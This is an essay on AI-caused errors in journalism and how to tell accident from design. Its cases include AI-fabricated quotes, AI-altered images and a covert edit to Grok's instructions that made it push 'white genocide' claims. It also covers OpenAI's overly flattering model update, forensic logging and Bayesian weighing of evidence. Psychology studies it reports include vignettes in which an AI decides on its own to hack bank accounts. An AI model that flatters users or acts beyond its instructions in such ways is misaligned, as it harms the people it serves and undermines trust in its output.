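On 14 April 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had secured a majority. The article falsely quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as saying that MPs who had left his party to join Carney's were "turncoats" who should resign their seats that night. The next day a reader replied to a Bluesky post by the paper's Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, saying she could not find the words in any of Poilievre's speeches from March. The quotation stayed online until 1 May. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that it also ran in print on page A7.

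The newspaper told Cyca that its reporter had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned a link to a video of a speech, along with what looked like a transcript but was a summary of his views. The editors' note, reproduced by Willison (2026), said that AI had rendered the summary as a quotation and that the reporter ought to have verified the tool's output. The note replaced the false words with genuine ones from a speech in April. It is unusually clear for an explanation of a fabrication, although the newspaper would not tell Cyca which tool the reporter had used. The newspaper attributed the delay to the reporter not being a regular user of Bluesky.

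The note blamed only the reporter, although the paper's policy also requires editors to review AI-assisted work. But a false quotation looks like a real one, and an editor who did not know it came from a chatbot had little reason to look up the speech. This is a reason to require reporters to tell their editors which passages came through an AI tool.

Nobody announced any penalty. On 12 May the New York Times emailed its freelancers to remind them of the ban on AI material, though no freelancer had written the article. The email, which Pugliese published in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, was worded as a periodic reminder. A spokesperson told Setty (2026), in *Erroneous AI*, that it was unrelated to recent events.

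Cyca thinks this shows a double standard. Earlier in the year the *Times* had dropped a freelance critic, Alex Preston, whose AI-assisted book review repeated parts of one in the *Guardian*, and King Features had dropped Buscaglia. She argues that firing freelancers lets a publication appear strict without examining its own procedures, while a bureau chief sets the standard for others. But the freelancers also used AI more heavily. Preston let it write parts of his review and Buscaglia filled a whole supplement with AI material, whereas the bureau chief took one quotation from a tool in an article in which no other fabrication has come to light. A false quotation from a party leader in a political story is still a serious error, and Cyca is right that newsrooms used to treat invented quotations as grounds for ending a career. However, the reporters in those older scandals knew they were inventing,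 so treating an unchecked AI answer "as seriously", as Cyca wants, would punish carelessness as harshly as fraud.

### Editors who took the blame and editors who were deceived

In the summer of 2024 CJ Baker, a reporter at the *Powell Tribune* in Wyoming, noticed odd phrases in a rival paper, the *Cody Enterprise*. One story, about a comedian leading a parade, ended with an explanation of how news articles put the most important information first. Baker found seven people who had never spoken to Aaron Pelczar, the *Enterprise* reporter who quoted them. Pelczar, who was new to journalism, told Baker that he had never intentionally tried to misquote anybody, and resigned. The *Enterprise* reviewed his two months of work and found seven stories with AI-generated quotations attributed to six people, including the state's governor.

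Pelczar insisted that his mistakes should not reflect on his editors, but the editor, Chris Bacon, disagreed. In an editorial quoted in *Reporter caught using artificial intelligence to create fake stories and quotes* (Hanson, 2024), he accepted that the error was apparently that of a hurried beginner who had trusted AI, but wrote that this did not matter: "It was my job." He also admitted that the paper had no AI policy, partly because it had seemed obvious that journalists should not write stories this way. Bacon gave an innocent explanation of his reporter's state of mind but did not use it to reduce his own responsibility, whereas other publishers tend to merge the two judgements.

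In May 2023, the *Irish Times* published an opinion column that accused Irish women who use fake tan of cultural appropriation. The author appeared to be Adriana Acosta-Cortez, a 29-year-old healthcare administrator from Ecuador. She had exchanged messages with the opinion desk for several days, accepted edits, told personal anecdotes and supplied links to research. Readers soon questioned whether she existed. The editor, Ruadhán Mac Cormaic, concluded that she did not, and that somebody had probably produced the column and its byline photograph at least partly with AI.

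ITV News' *Irish Times apology over apparent artificial intelligence composed article* quotes the editor's statement that the newspaper was the victim of "a deliberate and coordinated deception". He also apologised for a breach of readers' trust and admitted a gap in the checks made before publication. Only the claim of deception concerned intent, and it was true, since somebody had set out to fool the newspaper. But the hoaxer's guilt does not show that the newspaper was careful.

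The two editors' statements are therefore more alike than they seem. Each editor described someone else's state of mind and accepted a failure of his own, though Bacon began with his failure. That difference matters to readers because they have no contract with the hoaxer or the beginner and can only demand better checks from the newspaper.

A newsroom's claim that it was deceived also becomes a weaker defense as such hoaxes become more common. In 2025 *Wired* and Business Insider withdrew articles under the name Margaux Blanchard, a freelancer who appeared not to exist. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, reports that the *Mississippi Free Press* became suspicious of another such columnist only when the name on the invoice did not match the byline. *Wired* had caught Blanchard the same way. This kind of hoax was a surprise in Dublin in 2023 but a familiar risk by 2026, and a newsroom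 could reduce that risk by confirming a new writer's identity before publication rather than at payment.

### "Sloppiness" as a verdict

Fact-checkers often have to rate an error when they know little about how it happened. On 4 October 2025 the Slovenian Press Agency (STA) illustrated a story about a flotilla carrying aid to Gaza with a picture credited to Facebook. Lara Drugovič of the fact-checking site Razkrinkavanje.si asked an expert at the University of Ljubljana to examine it. He found distorted lettering on the ships and a flag detached from its pole, and a detection program gave a 99.6 per cent probability that the picture was AI-generated. STA removed the picture when Drugovič asked about it, and its editor-in-chief, Aljoša Rehar, called its use a mistake and promised new measures.

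The site classed STA's use of the picture as "sloppiness", a category between deliberate deception and blameless error. This is roughly equivalent to negligence, and the evidence supports it, since a national news agency had taken a picture from a social network and missed flaws that an expert could point out. But the reason the site gave was that STA had acknowledged the mistake and removed the picture.

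That reason makes the category easy to apply, because anybody can see whether an outlet has corrected itself, but a correction is weak evidence of what happened before publication. A propagandist who has been caught can delete a picture and apologise as fast as an honest editor, and an honest but stubborn editor may defend a fake for weeks. Promptly admitting an error may earn leniency, as it may for lawyers who file invented cases, but it cannot establish what anybody knew at publication. The German council's method is clearer on this point because it treats checking and correcting as separate duties, so a newspaper can breach one without breaching the other.

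heise online's *The AI images in the "heute journal" are a serious breach*, a commentary on the ZDF affair, starts from Hanlon's razor, the maxim that one should not blame malice for what stupidity can explain. It argues that the midday version largely rules out stupidity, because that version used authentic footage at the same point and somebody replaced it. The earlier version does show that someone deliberately replaced the footage, but not that they knew the new clip was fake. A person preparing a tighter edit for the evening might look for a more dramatic clip and not examine it, and a journalist who knew it was fake would have had a strong reason to hide the watermark. "Sloppy" fits what is known about ZDF better than "deceitful", even if it sounds mild for a flagship news programme.

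### The last human and the system

Newsrooms usually blame the person who last handled the material, and critics object that this spares the managers who cut the checking or brought in the tool. A case at the *Sacramento Bee* supports this objection well. The newspaper's owner, McClatchy, uses an AI program to rewrite reporters' stories for different audiences. A McClatchy negotiator told the staff's union that the program "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026 the program rewrote a story about sexual assault allegations against a congressman, and one sentence in the new version confused the experiences of different women. The original reporters had reviewed that version, as company policy required, and missed the mistake.

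When somebody noticed the line, the paper removed it but printed no correction, which Setty says apparently breached McClatchy's policy. A company executive, Greg Farmer, said that its journalists had reviewed the article and confirmed it was factual, and that an editor had later thought it unclear which anonymous witness had made a certain statement. His account has the reporters vouching for the text and leaves out the company's choice of the program. Setty points out that reporters now have to search machine-made copy for errors they would never have introduced themselves. They risk becoming what the researcher Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", the human part of a system that takes the blame when the system fails.

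The objection fits ZDF less well. By the broadcaster's account, Albrecht chose the clips herself, and no manager had forced an AI tool on her. But a month earlier, AFP's fact-checkers had found that ZDF had carried an AI-generated picture supposedly showing the captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Its managers therefore had notice that such material was getting on screen, yet they announced retraining only after the second failure. osna.fm's *Himmler Re‑elected as ZDF Director Amid AI‑Video Scandal, Vows Comprehensive Verification Overhaul* reports that the supervisory council re-elected the director, the only remaining candidate, by 48 votes out of 53.

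The opposite objection is that blaming the system excuses everyone. ZDF did this for a couple of days when it blamed a "technical error", and the Australian broadcaster Nine had done it in 2024 when it attributed an altered photograph of a politician to automation in Photoshop. More subtly, the picture agencies' position paper describes authenticity as the joint work of photographers, agencies, picture desks and publishers, and says that whoever expects higher standards should pay for them. The point about money is fair, since checking takes staff and both agencies and newspapers are short of them. But if everyone shares the responsibility and nobody can guarantee the result, a careless agency can use that to excuse any mistake.

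Both objections are right about some cases, and they are compatible. Managers make decisions that are as specific as a reporter's. Somebody at the *Inquirer* agreed to print a supplement that no editor would read, and somebody at McClatchy decided to have reporters check rewritten copy on top of their other work. The preamble to Deutscher Presserat's *Publizistische Grundsätze (Pressekodex)* (2025) already reminds publishers, as well as editors and journalists, of their responsibility to the public. A publisher that names the reporter who failed to check a quotation could also state how much time the reporter had, who was supposed to read the article next, and who made that arrangement. Bacon's editorial in Cody came close to this, at a small paper where the person who should have caught the error also wrote the apology.

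## Telling an accident from a deliberate act

A quick correction shows little about what happened before publication, so telling an accident from a deliberate act requires other evidence. The most direct evidence is the original file, the instructions given to the tool, and a log of what it did. Outsiders without these can rerun the tool on the same material and on similar material, ask who gained from the change, and look at how the people involved behaved once others noticed it.

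Whether the harm was accidental or deliberate also depends on whose act is in question. In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) explore systems they call "malicious by design". A press officer who only wanted a sharper picture could use such a system without knowing it, and evidence of the press officer's innocence would not show that the developer was innocent too.

### Files, instructions and logs

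Comparing the edited image with the original shows what changed. In the Polish photograph, the faces were altered too, which suggested that the edit was not aimed at the slogan. Such inferences can be wrong in either direction, since a tool may accidentally garble only a small patch of lettering, and someone who wanted the slogan gone could have used a tool that also spoiled the faces. The comparison also requires the file that was put into the tool, which may be a cropped or compressed copy of the photographer's.

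A user who told the tool to remove the slogan almost certainly wanted it gone. An instruction like "Sharpen this picture" does less to show that the user meant no harm, because they might have run it ten times and kept the one version without the slogan. A log of every attempt would show this. But even a complete log cannot record what the user noticed on the screen, which determines whether they acted knowingly or carelessly.

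The records that could help tell an accident from a deliberate act are often missing or out of reach. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an AI agent uses, and give them to investigators on request. Public incident databases depend on voluntary reports and usually lack this material.

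Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort investigators by what they can access. A developer has the model and its training data, a firm that deploys somebody else's model has the prompts and logs, and a regulator may have only the inputs and outputs. The exact text a model received is usually lost after the request unless somebody saves it. The training data last much longer but stay with the developer. In the paper's invented example, an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer traces this with high confidence to corrupted training examples, and the firm can rule out some other causes. The regulator can establish only that the assistant behaved badly, because by then the developer has updated the model.

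Even with full access, a company may be telling the truth when it says it cannot explain an error. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made one of its models excessively flattering. As Ezell and colleagues recount, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, had together caused the problem.

### Nine News and the MP's dress

On 29 January 2024, Nine News in Melbourne introduced a report on duck hunting with a picture of Georgie Purcell, a state MP for the Animal Justice Party. She wore a white dress in the original photograph, but the broadcast version gave her a top that exposed her midriff, and she complained that it had also enlarged her breasts. Hugh Nailon, the programme's director, apologised and blamed "automation by Photoshop" during resizing. TV Tonight's *Were AI tools to blame in Nine photo error after all?* reports both his explanation and the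 reply from Adobe, which makes Photoshop, that any changes "would have required human intervention and approval".

Several news outlets presented Adobe's reply as casting doubt on Nine's account, but Cam Wilson, writing for the Australian news site Crikey, pointed out that the two statements are compatible. Nine had never claimed that the program ran or aired the picture without human involvement. Adobe's reply establishes that somebody at Nine used the tool and accepted the result, but not whether that person had asked for a bare midriff or even noticed one.

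Nine then gave details that others could check. It told Dunstan and Ortolan (2024), in *An AI-Generated Image of a Victorian MP Raises Wider Questions*, that its staff had started from a copy of a newspaper photograph, cropped above Purcell's waist, and had used "generative expand", which extends a picture beyond its edges. The tool needs no written instruction, according to Thomson (2024), in *Nine was slammed for ‘AI editing’ a Victorian MP’s dress*. If the photograph reaches her hips, the tool continues the dress, but with a tighter crop it has to generate what lies below. A sceptic who tested the tool on the wider photograph would have wrongly concluded that Nine's story was impossible.

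Journalists at the ABC, the Australian public broadcaster, tried the tool on a colleague's photograph cut off just above the chin. It produced several torsos in different clothes, including a buttoned-up shirt and one with several buttons undone. Wilson installed a fresh copy of Photoshop, extended pictures of three male and three female politicians downwards without typing any instructions, and looked only at the first three versions offered each time. Men in suits always got suits, and men in T-shirts got full-length trousers. Purcell got bikini briefs or tiny shorts. Pauline Hanson, a party leader, got a short dress in one picture and sports tights with a bare midriff in another, and the state premier, Jacinta Allan, got briefs. Only one picture of a woman came back with trousers. Wilson called his experiment "far from scientific", because he made few attempts and his pictures varied.

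These tests make Nine's account credible because the tool can do this sort of thing unasked, but they do not establish that it did so that day. Photoshop would have the same tendency even if somebody at Nine had typed a request for a crop top, and neither test reproduced the broadcast picture. Nine's records could show whether anybody typed an instruction and what the rejected versions looked like. Purcell's complaint about her breasts also needs explaining, because expanding a picture downwards adds material below the old edge and should hardly affect anything above it. Somebody could check this by laying the cropped file over the broadcast picture. Content credentials, a history of edits that travels with a file, might have settled several of these questions, but Thomson notes that they were not yet in wide use.

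Because the tool treats men and women differently, part of the inquiry concerns Adobe. A tool that undresses women but leaves men's trousers on is not making random errors, though it could do this without anyone at Adobe wanting it to. Adobe trained the model on stock photographs and similar material, and Shaanan Cohney, a technology researcher at the University of Melbourne, told the ABC that outsiders can hardly know what stereotypes it contains. But once a journalist has published such a test, Adobe is making a deliberate choice if it leaves the tool unchanged.

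### Canva and the missing word

Magic Layers, a feature of the design program Canva, splits a flat image into parts that a user can edit separately. This task doesn't require changing any words. In April 2026 a user called Rosie used it on a poster reading "cats for Palestine" and got "cats for Ukraine". PetaPixel's *Canva’s New AI-Powered Tool Caught Swapping ‘Palestine’ for ‘Ukraine’* (2026) reports that other users got the same substitution each time, while words such as "Gaza" were unchanged. Canva apologised, said it had fixed the fault, and promised extra checks. According to Gizmodo's *Canva Admits Its AI Tool Removed ‘Palestine’ From Designs*, the company called the problem isolated and began an audit, but the cause remained unknown.

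The repeated results show that Rosie didn't fake the poster. They are much weaker evidence that the error was an accident on Canva's part, because a rule that an employee wrote into the tool would produce the same error just as reliably as a pattern the model learned in training.

The words the tool left alone are more informative. Somebody who wanted to suppress pro-Palestinian designs would probably have blocked "Gaza" too, and would have had little reason to insert another country's name. A pattern learned in training could explain both facts. The tool presumably has to rebuild lettering from an image, and if its training material contained many more slogans ending in "for Ukraine" than in "for Palestine", it might complete the phrase that way. But a crude filter could also explain them. If somebody had blocked the word "Palestine", the model might have filled the gap with the most likely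 alternative.

Further tests could have distinguished between these explanations. A filter on the word "Palestine" should also have changed a road sign for Palestine, Texas, whereas a tendency to complete slogans might have left the sign alone and altered "cats for Pakistan". Canva's quick repair was right for its customers, but it meant outsiders could no longer run these tests.

A lopsided pattern can also come from an omission. In September 2024 a video showed Amazon's Alexa giving reasons to vote for Kamala Harris and refusing to give any for Donald Trump. Wehner (2025), in *Apple iPhone's voice-to-text feature periodically shows 'Trump' when user says 'racist'*, cites a person familiar with Amazon's explanation to congressional staff, who said employees had written refusals for Trump and Joe Biden but not for Harris, because few users asked about her. If that is right, Amazon intended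 a neutral rule, and the answers favored Harris because employees had neglected to extend it to her. Anyone who saw only the two answers would reasonably have suspected bias.

### Apple's dictation and the word "racist"

In February 2025 iPhone owners noticed that when they dictated the word "racist", the screen sometimes briefly displayed "Trump" before correcting itself. Apple blamed its speech recognition model, which it said could briefly display a word with overlapping sounds, and said that other words containing an "r" triggered the same error. BBC's *Apple AI tool transcribed the word 'racist' as 'Trump'* quotes Peter Bell, a professor of speech technology at Edinburgh, who called Apple's explanation "just not plausible" and thought it more likely that somebody had altered the software. 9to5Mac's *Apple blames 'phonetic overlap' for iOS dictation replacing 'racist' with 'Trump'* reports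 that John Burkey, a former member of Apple's Siri team, said the fault began after an update to Apple's servers and smelled "like a serious prank".

The New York Times' *Apple’s dictation system transcribes the word ‘racist’ as ‘Trump’* (2025) records that the newspaper's reporters reproduced the error several times. Fox News learned more because it also noted when the error did not appear. According to Wehner, the phone usually wrote "racist" correctly, occasionally wrote "Trump", and at other times wrote "reinhold" or "you". A line of code that replaced "racist" with "Trump" would be unlikely to produce "reinhold". Burkey had also wondered whether somebody had slipped something into the data, which could well cause an occasional error.

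9to5Mac points out that the *Wall Street Journal* found the same error with "rampage" and "rampant". That supports Apple's account, since a prankster would presumably have targeted only "racist". But it does not explain why the wrong word was "Trump" rather than, say, "rabbit". AppleInsider, a news site about Apple, suggested that "racist" had often appeared near the president's name in the training data. That could explain the error with "racist", but less easily the one with "rampage". Burkey found the self-correction suspicious, but if the software shows provisional guesses and then revises them, as Apple says, an innocent error would also correct itself.

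There was about a day to test all this. The Associated Press could not reproduce the error on the Wednesday, when Apple was already rolling out a repair (*Apple to fix iPhone dictation glitch*, 2025). Failing to reproduce an error is weak evidence. If a tool makes a particular mistake once in twenty attempts, ten attempts will miss it about 60 per cent of the time, and the developer may have changed the tool between the error and the test. Apple's record of the server update, and of what its engineers removed to fix the fault, would be far better evidence, but its public statements described neither.

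Asking who gained does not help much here. Apple had announced more than $500 billion of investment in the United States that same week, amid Trump's tariff threats, so its management had good reason not to insult him. This makes a company decision very unlikely, but it doesn't change the likelihood that a single employee did it. The writer at 9to5Mac chose to believe it was a prank by somebody annoyed at Apple's courtship of Trump, but gave no evidence beyond that motive. Almost any politically awkward error pleases some people, so someone nearly always has a motive.

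### The change to Grok's instructions

xAI, unlike Nine, Canva and Apple, admitted that somebody had acted deliberately. On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok answered questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true. She got a paragraph about attacks on white farmers. Newsday (2025) reports her conclusion that somebody had "hard-coded" the answer, because chatbot replies normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. Her inference was strong. A model can pick up odd associations in training, but hardly one that connects a dog show, baseball and television with the same few sentences about South Africa.

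Late on Thursday xAI confirmed most of this, saying that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, Pacific time, directing it "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Golbeck had also guessed that whoever did it had made a mistake that caused the answer to come up much more often than intended. If so, someone deliberately made Grok take a certain line on South Africa, but its doing so in unrelated replies, such as one to a picture of a dog, was an accident.

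xAI did not name the person or publish the altered instruction. The phrase "rogue employee" came from Grok itself. NDTV (2025) quotes it from a reply to xAI's own announcement, and a language model could easily have composed it from that announcement. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* suspects Elon Musk. The day before, he had shared a claim that each of a row of roadside crosses stood for a murdered white farmer, and Grok had contradicted it when users asked. He was also travelling in the Middle East, where the change took place in the early afternoon. But Gizmodo acknowledges that it has no proof, and that employees might have wanted to tilt the chatbot in their employer's favour. The hour excludes hardly anybody.

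xAI had a similar explanation in February 2025, when Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Trump. A co-founder blamed an employee who had changed them without asking. A second unauthorised change three months later makes an isolated lapse harder to believe, though it fits poor controls as well as it fits management that tolerated such changes.

Conduct after discovery is most informative when a guilty party would have strong reason to avoid it. Canva's apology is weak evidence because a guilty company could easily have apologized too. Silence is also weak evidence, since a careful company may say nothing until it has investigated. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and that somebody deleted many of the replies. The deletions stopped the falsehoods from spreading but also removed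 evidence that outsiders could have examined.

xAI's promise to publish Grok's instructions was worth more, because it exposed the company to later checks. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the instructions that xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July 2025 the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, while a version for businesses that ran without those instructions answered much more neutrally. The reporters could vary the instructions and see what followed, which nobody outside Canva or Apple was able to do. And somebody had written each instruction on purpose.

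### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

Most of these findings make one explanation more likely without proving it. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change. Let D be the explanation that somebody asked for an alteration, A the explanation that the tool made it unasked, and E a new piece of evidence. The probability of each explanation, given the evidence, is

P(D given E) = P(D) × P(E given D) ÷ P(E)

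P(A given E) = P(A) × P(E given A) ÷ P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is hard to estimate. The result is

odds of design after the evidence = odds of design before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of design are the probability that the alteration was deliberate (D) divided by the probability that it was accidental (A). The likelihood ratio, P(E given D) divided by P(E given A), is how many times likelier the evidence (E) is if the alteration was deliberate than if it was accidental. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of design, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

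Suppose a party's press office enhances a photograph of a rally and a rival's banner disappears from it. One observer thinks such offices almost never doctor pictures and starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the removal was deliberate. Another has watched this office for years and starts at 1 to 1. Both then consider that the change suits the party. A deliberate edit would suit it perhaps 90 per cent of the time and an accidental one 30 per cent, so this evidence triples each observer's odds.

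Next, a journalist runs the original through the same tool with a neutral instruction, and the banner disappears again. If the tool removed the banner unasked the first time, it might well do so again, say with a probability of 50 per cent. If somebody asked for the removal, there is no particular reason to expect it in a neutral run, so the probability might be 5 per cent. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 1/10.

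| | Trusting observer | Suspicious observer |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 to 99 (1%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| The change suits the party (ratio 3) | 3 to 99 (about 3%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |
| A re-run reproduces it (ratio 1/10) | 3 to 990 (about 0.3%) | 3 to 10 (about 23%) |

Both observers reason correctly and give each piece of evidence the same weight. They disagree because they started with different probabilities, which may be reasonable if one of them knows more about the office's record. How much a publisher's identity sways real audiences is a question for experiments. The weak evidence widened the gap between the observers from 49 percentage points to 72, and the re-run narrowed it to about 23. Another finding with a ratio of 1/10, such as a log containing only the neutral instruction, would leave the suspicious observer at about 3 per cent. If, instead of the re-run, somebody had found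 a log with the instruction "remove the banner", and that was a thousand times more likely if the act was deliberate, the trusting observer would have gone from 3 per cent to 97 and the suspicious one to almost 100.

Strong evidence brings people closer to agreement only if they accept its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is after a deliberate act and after an accident. A critic who thinks the office forged the log will give it a ratio near 1. If a guilty office is more likely to apologize than an innocent one, then an innocent office is more likely to stay silent, so a critic who would count either response as a sign of guilt is no longer weighing evidence.

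The ratio also depends on who is suspected. The Canva re-runs count heavily against the theory that Rosie doctored her own poster. They do little to distinguish a rule written by somebody at Canva from a learned habit, because both would repeat, so the ratio there is close to 1. It would also be a mistake to multiply the ratio again for each new user who gets the same result, because after the first few, the next is expected under either theory.

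Re-running the tool also provides weaker evidence when the result was predictable. Someone who already knew that image generators tend to put women in fewer clothes would have learned little from Crikey's test, and should have thought Nine's explanation fairly likely before it.

The ratio of 3 in the example is probably too high for most cases that become news. Dictation software makes countless errors, but people rarely post videos of ones like a phone typing "reinhold". The public mostly hears about errors that happen to carry a political meaning. Among those cases, an accident will look pointed nearly as often as a deliberate act does, so the ratio falls towards 1.

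On the example's figures, even the suspicious observer should judge a deliberate act much less likely than the balance of probabilities standard in a civil court requires, though the press office could still have been negligent.

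## How people divide blame between humans and machines

People who see an altered photograph rarely calculate likelihood ratios before blaming someone. To study how people assign blame, psychologists usually give volunteers a vignette, a short invented story, and ask who was at fault and how much. In the past decade, many of these stories have included machines. Jurors and newspaper readers presumably judge real cases in a similar way, though the facts they get are rarely as clear.

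### The questions people ask

Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe set out an influential account of everyday blame, the Path Model, in *A Theory of Blame* (2014). In this model, people who notice that something bad has happened ask whether a particular person caused it and, if so, whether the person did it intentionally. If they think it was intentional, they consider the person's reasons, and a good reason can remove the blame, as when a surgeon cuts a patient open. If they think it was unintentional, they ask whether the person had a duty to prevent the outcome and could have done so. Someone who had no such duty, or could not have prevented the outcome, gets little blame.

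In the Poznań case, a critic who thinks the ministry's staff removed the slogan on purpose will ask why they did it, and will probably disapprove of the reason. A reader who believes the ministry will ask whether its staff should have compared the two pictures, and whether they could have. These last two questions, which apply to unintentional harm, are close to the legal test for negligence.

Mark Alicke, a social psychologist, thinks people often want to blame someone first and then judge causation, intent and foresight in a way that supports it. In an experiment he published in 1992, participants read about a man who speeds home and has a crash that also has another cause, such as oil on the road. Some read that he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others that he was hurrying to hide cocaine. The cocaine group named him as the main cause more often, although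 he drove identically in both versions. If Alicke is right, a log that clears a press officer will persuade fewer people than we would expect from the Path Model.

### Foreseen harm and foreseen benefit

Judgements of intent can also depend on whether the result was bad, a pattern philosophers call the side-effect effect. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants the profit. The company goes ahead, and the environment suffers. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment. Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman had caused it intentionally. Only 23 per cent of the other group said he had helped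 intentionally.

Knobe thinks people apply the word "intentionally" partly according to their moral view of the outcome. This fits poorly with the Path Model, in which people decide whether an act was intentional before they assign blame. Some critics think the participants wanted to condemn the chairman and avoided "not intentionally" because it sounds like an excuse. Others point out that going ahead despite a good reason not to reveals something about a man, while accepting a side benefit does not.

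Suppose an assistant warns a press officer that an enhancement tool will wipe out the small lettering in a picture of a crowd, and she replies that she only cares about the faces. Many people would probably say she removed the lettering intentionally if it was a protest slogan, but few would say so if it was an obscene insult. The criminal law's rule on oblique intent treats the two cases alike, because it depends only on how certain the result was and whether she realised it.

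The effect requires foresight, though. In Knobe's story, the vice-president tells the chairman plainly what will happen, whereas most people who use an AI tool can say that nobody warned them. A developer that has measured how often its tool garbles lettering is much more like the chairman.

People will attribute a guilty state of mind to a machine. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer had 513 people read about a human, a corporation or a robot that knowingly risked serious harm. Participants judged all three similarly reckless and blamed them about equally. But they blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people are wary of excusing the responsible human.

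### A harmless request and a harmful result

In cases of unrequested alteration, a user asks for something innocent and the AI tool adds harmful content. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments on a more dramatic story that also starts with an innocent request. A user tells an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking into bank accounts. British and American volunteers rated each party's blame, causal contribution and foresight from 0 to 100.

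In the opening experiment, 50 people gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45. Causation ratings were similar, at 80 for the AI and 42 for the user. Carro and Lagnado then varied who had chosen what. In some versions the user ordered the hacking, and in others the AI decided on its own to seek power and get money for that purpose. They also swapped the roles, with an AI giving the instruction and a human doing the hacking.

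| What happens in the story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking and the AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI sets its own goal and chooses to hack | 49 | 73 |
| The AI orders the hacking and a human does it | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money and a human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

A user who orders a crime gets most of the blame, as criminal lawyers would expect. But participants blame a human more than an AI for the same behavior. A human who merely asks for money gets a blame rating of 50, compared with 26 for an AI that makes the same request. A human who obeys an order to hack gets 87, compared with 47 for an AI. Carro and Lagnado think autonomy explains the difference, because participants assume that a person can refuse an instruction but doubt that an AI can.

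The user's rating of 50 is also striking because she asked for nothing wrong. Her rating barely changes when the AI also invents the goal, so many participants seem to hold her partly to blame for starting the AI.

Another experiment added the AI's developer. In the version with a criminal user, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, and the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version with a harmless request, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants gave both developers similar ratings, although a lawyer would call the first reckless and the second probably negligent. The two stories also had different users, so the comparison doesn't isolate the developer's conduct. Adding the developer lowered the blame on the user, especially the one whose request was harmless, but left the blame on the AI about the same.

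Similarly, the innocent user's blame fell from 50 to 28 when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so blaming one more did not require blaming another less. A press office that explains its software in detail might therefore reduce the blame on its own staff, even if the explanation adds no facts about what they did.

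These results do not apply directly to altered photographs, because participants read a story that states what the AI "decided". A photo enhancer makes no such decision, and people who see its output do not know what anyone asked for.

### Developers, users and the machine itself

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) examines what makes people blame a developer more than a user, or the reverse, in three studies with 1,153 participants. In one, 406 Americans read about a woman who goes to an emergency room with discomfort in her left arm and nausea, both common signs of a heart attack. The hospital's AI system classifies her as non-critical, and she waits for eight hours. In some versions a doctor then gives her medication, and in others she dies. Depending on the version, the system gives no reason for its decision, an ordinary medical reason, or the reason that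 she is a woman.

The system's sexist reason mainly increased the blame on the developer, and the patient's death mainly increased the blame on the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls, because a developer can shape the system's reasons and a hospital decides whether to rely on it. Blaming the hospital more because the patient died is harder to justify, since the hospital did the same thing in both versions and was lucky in one. If readers judge publishers in the same way, an unchecked picture that ruins somebody's career will bring far more blame than an unchecked picture that harms nobody.

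Neither change made much difference to how much participants blamed the machine. That depended most on whether they thought a machine was a suitable thing to blame at all. Those who thought so blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans. Others wrote that it only did what its makers had programmed it to do, and they blamed it less. In another study, Lima and colleagues tried to vary how autonomous the system seemed, but the attempt failed, so they could not test directly whether autonomy was the reason.

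People can want to punish a machine even when they doubt that punishment would do any good. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) reports a study in which 3,315 Americans judged AI programs, robots and humans, along with others who might be liable, such as manufacturers. Participants assigned punishment to the automated agents but doubted that it would deter anyone or provide retribution. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (2023), participants held both users and developers legally responsible, and expected developers to pay higher damages.

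### What happens when jurors cannot blame the AI

A real jury cannot find against a chatbot, because a chatbot is not a legal person. A juror who thinks the chatbot deserves part of the blame has to assign that part elsewhere. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that tracked where that blame went.

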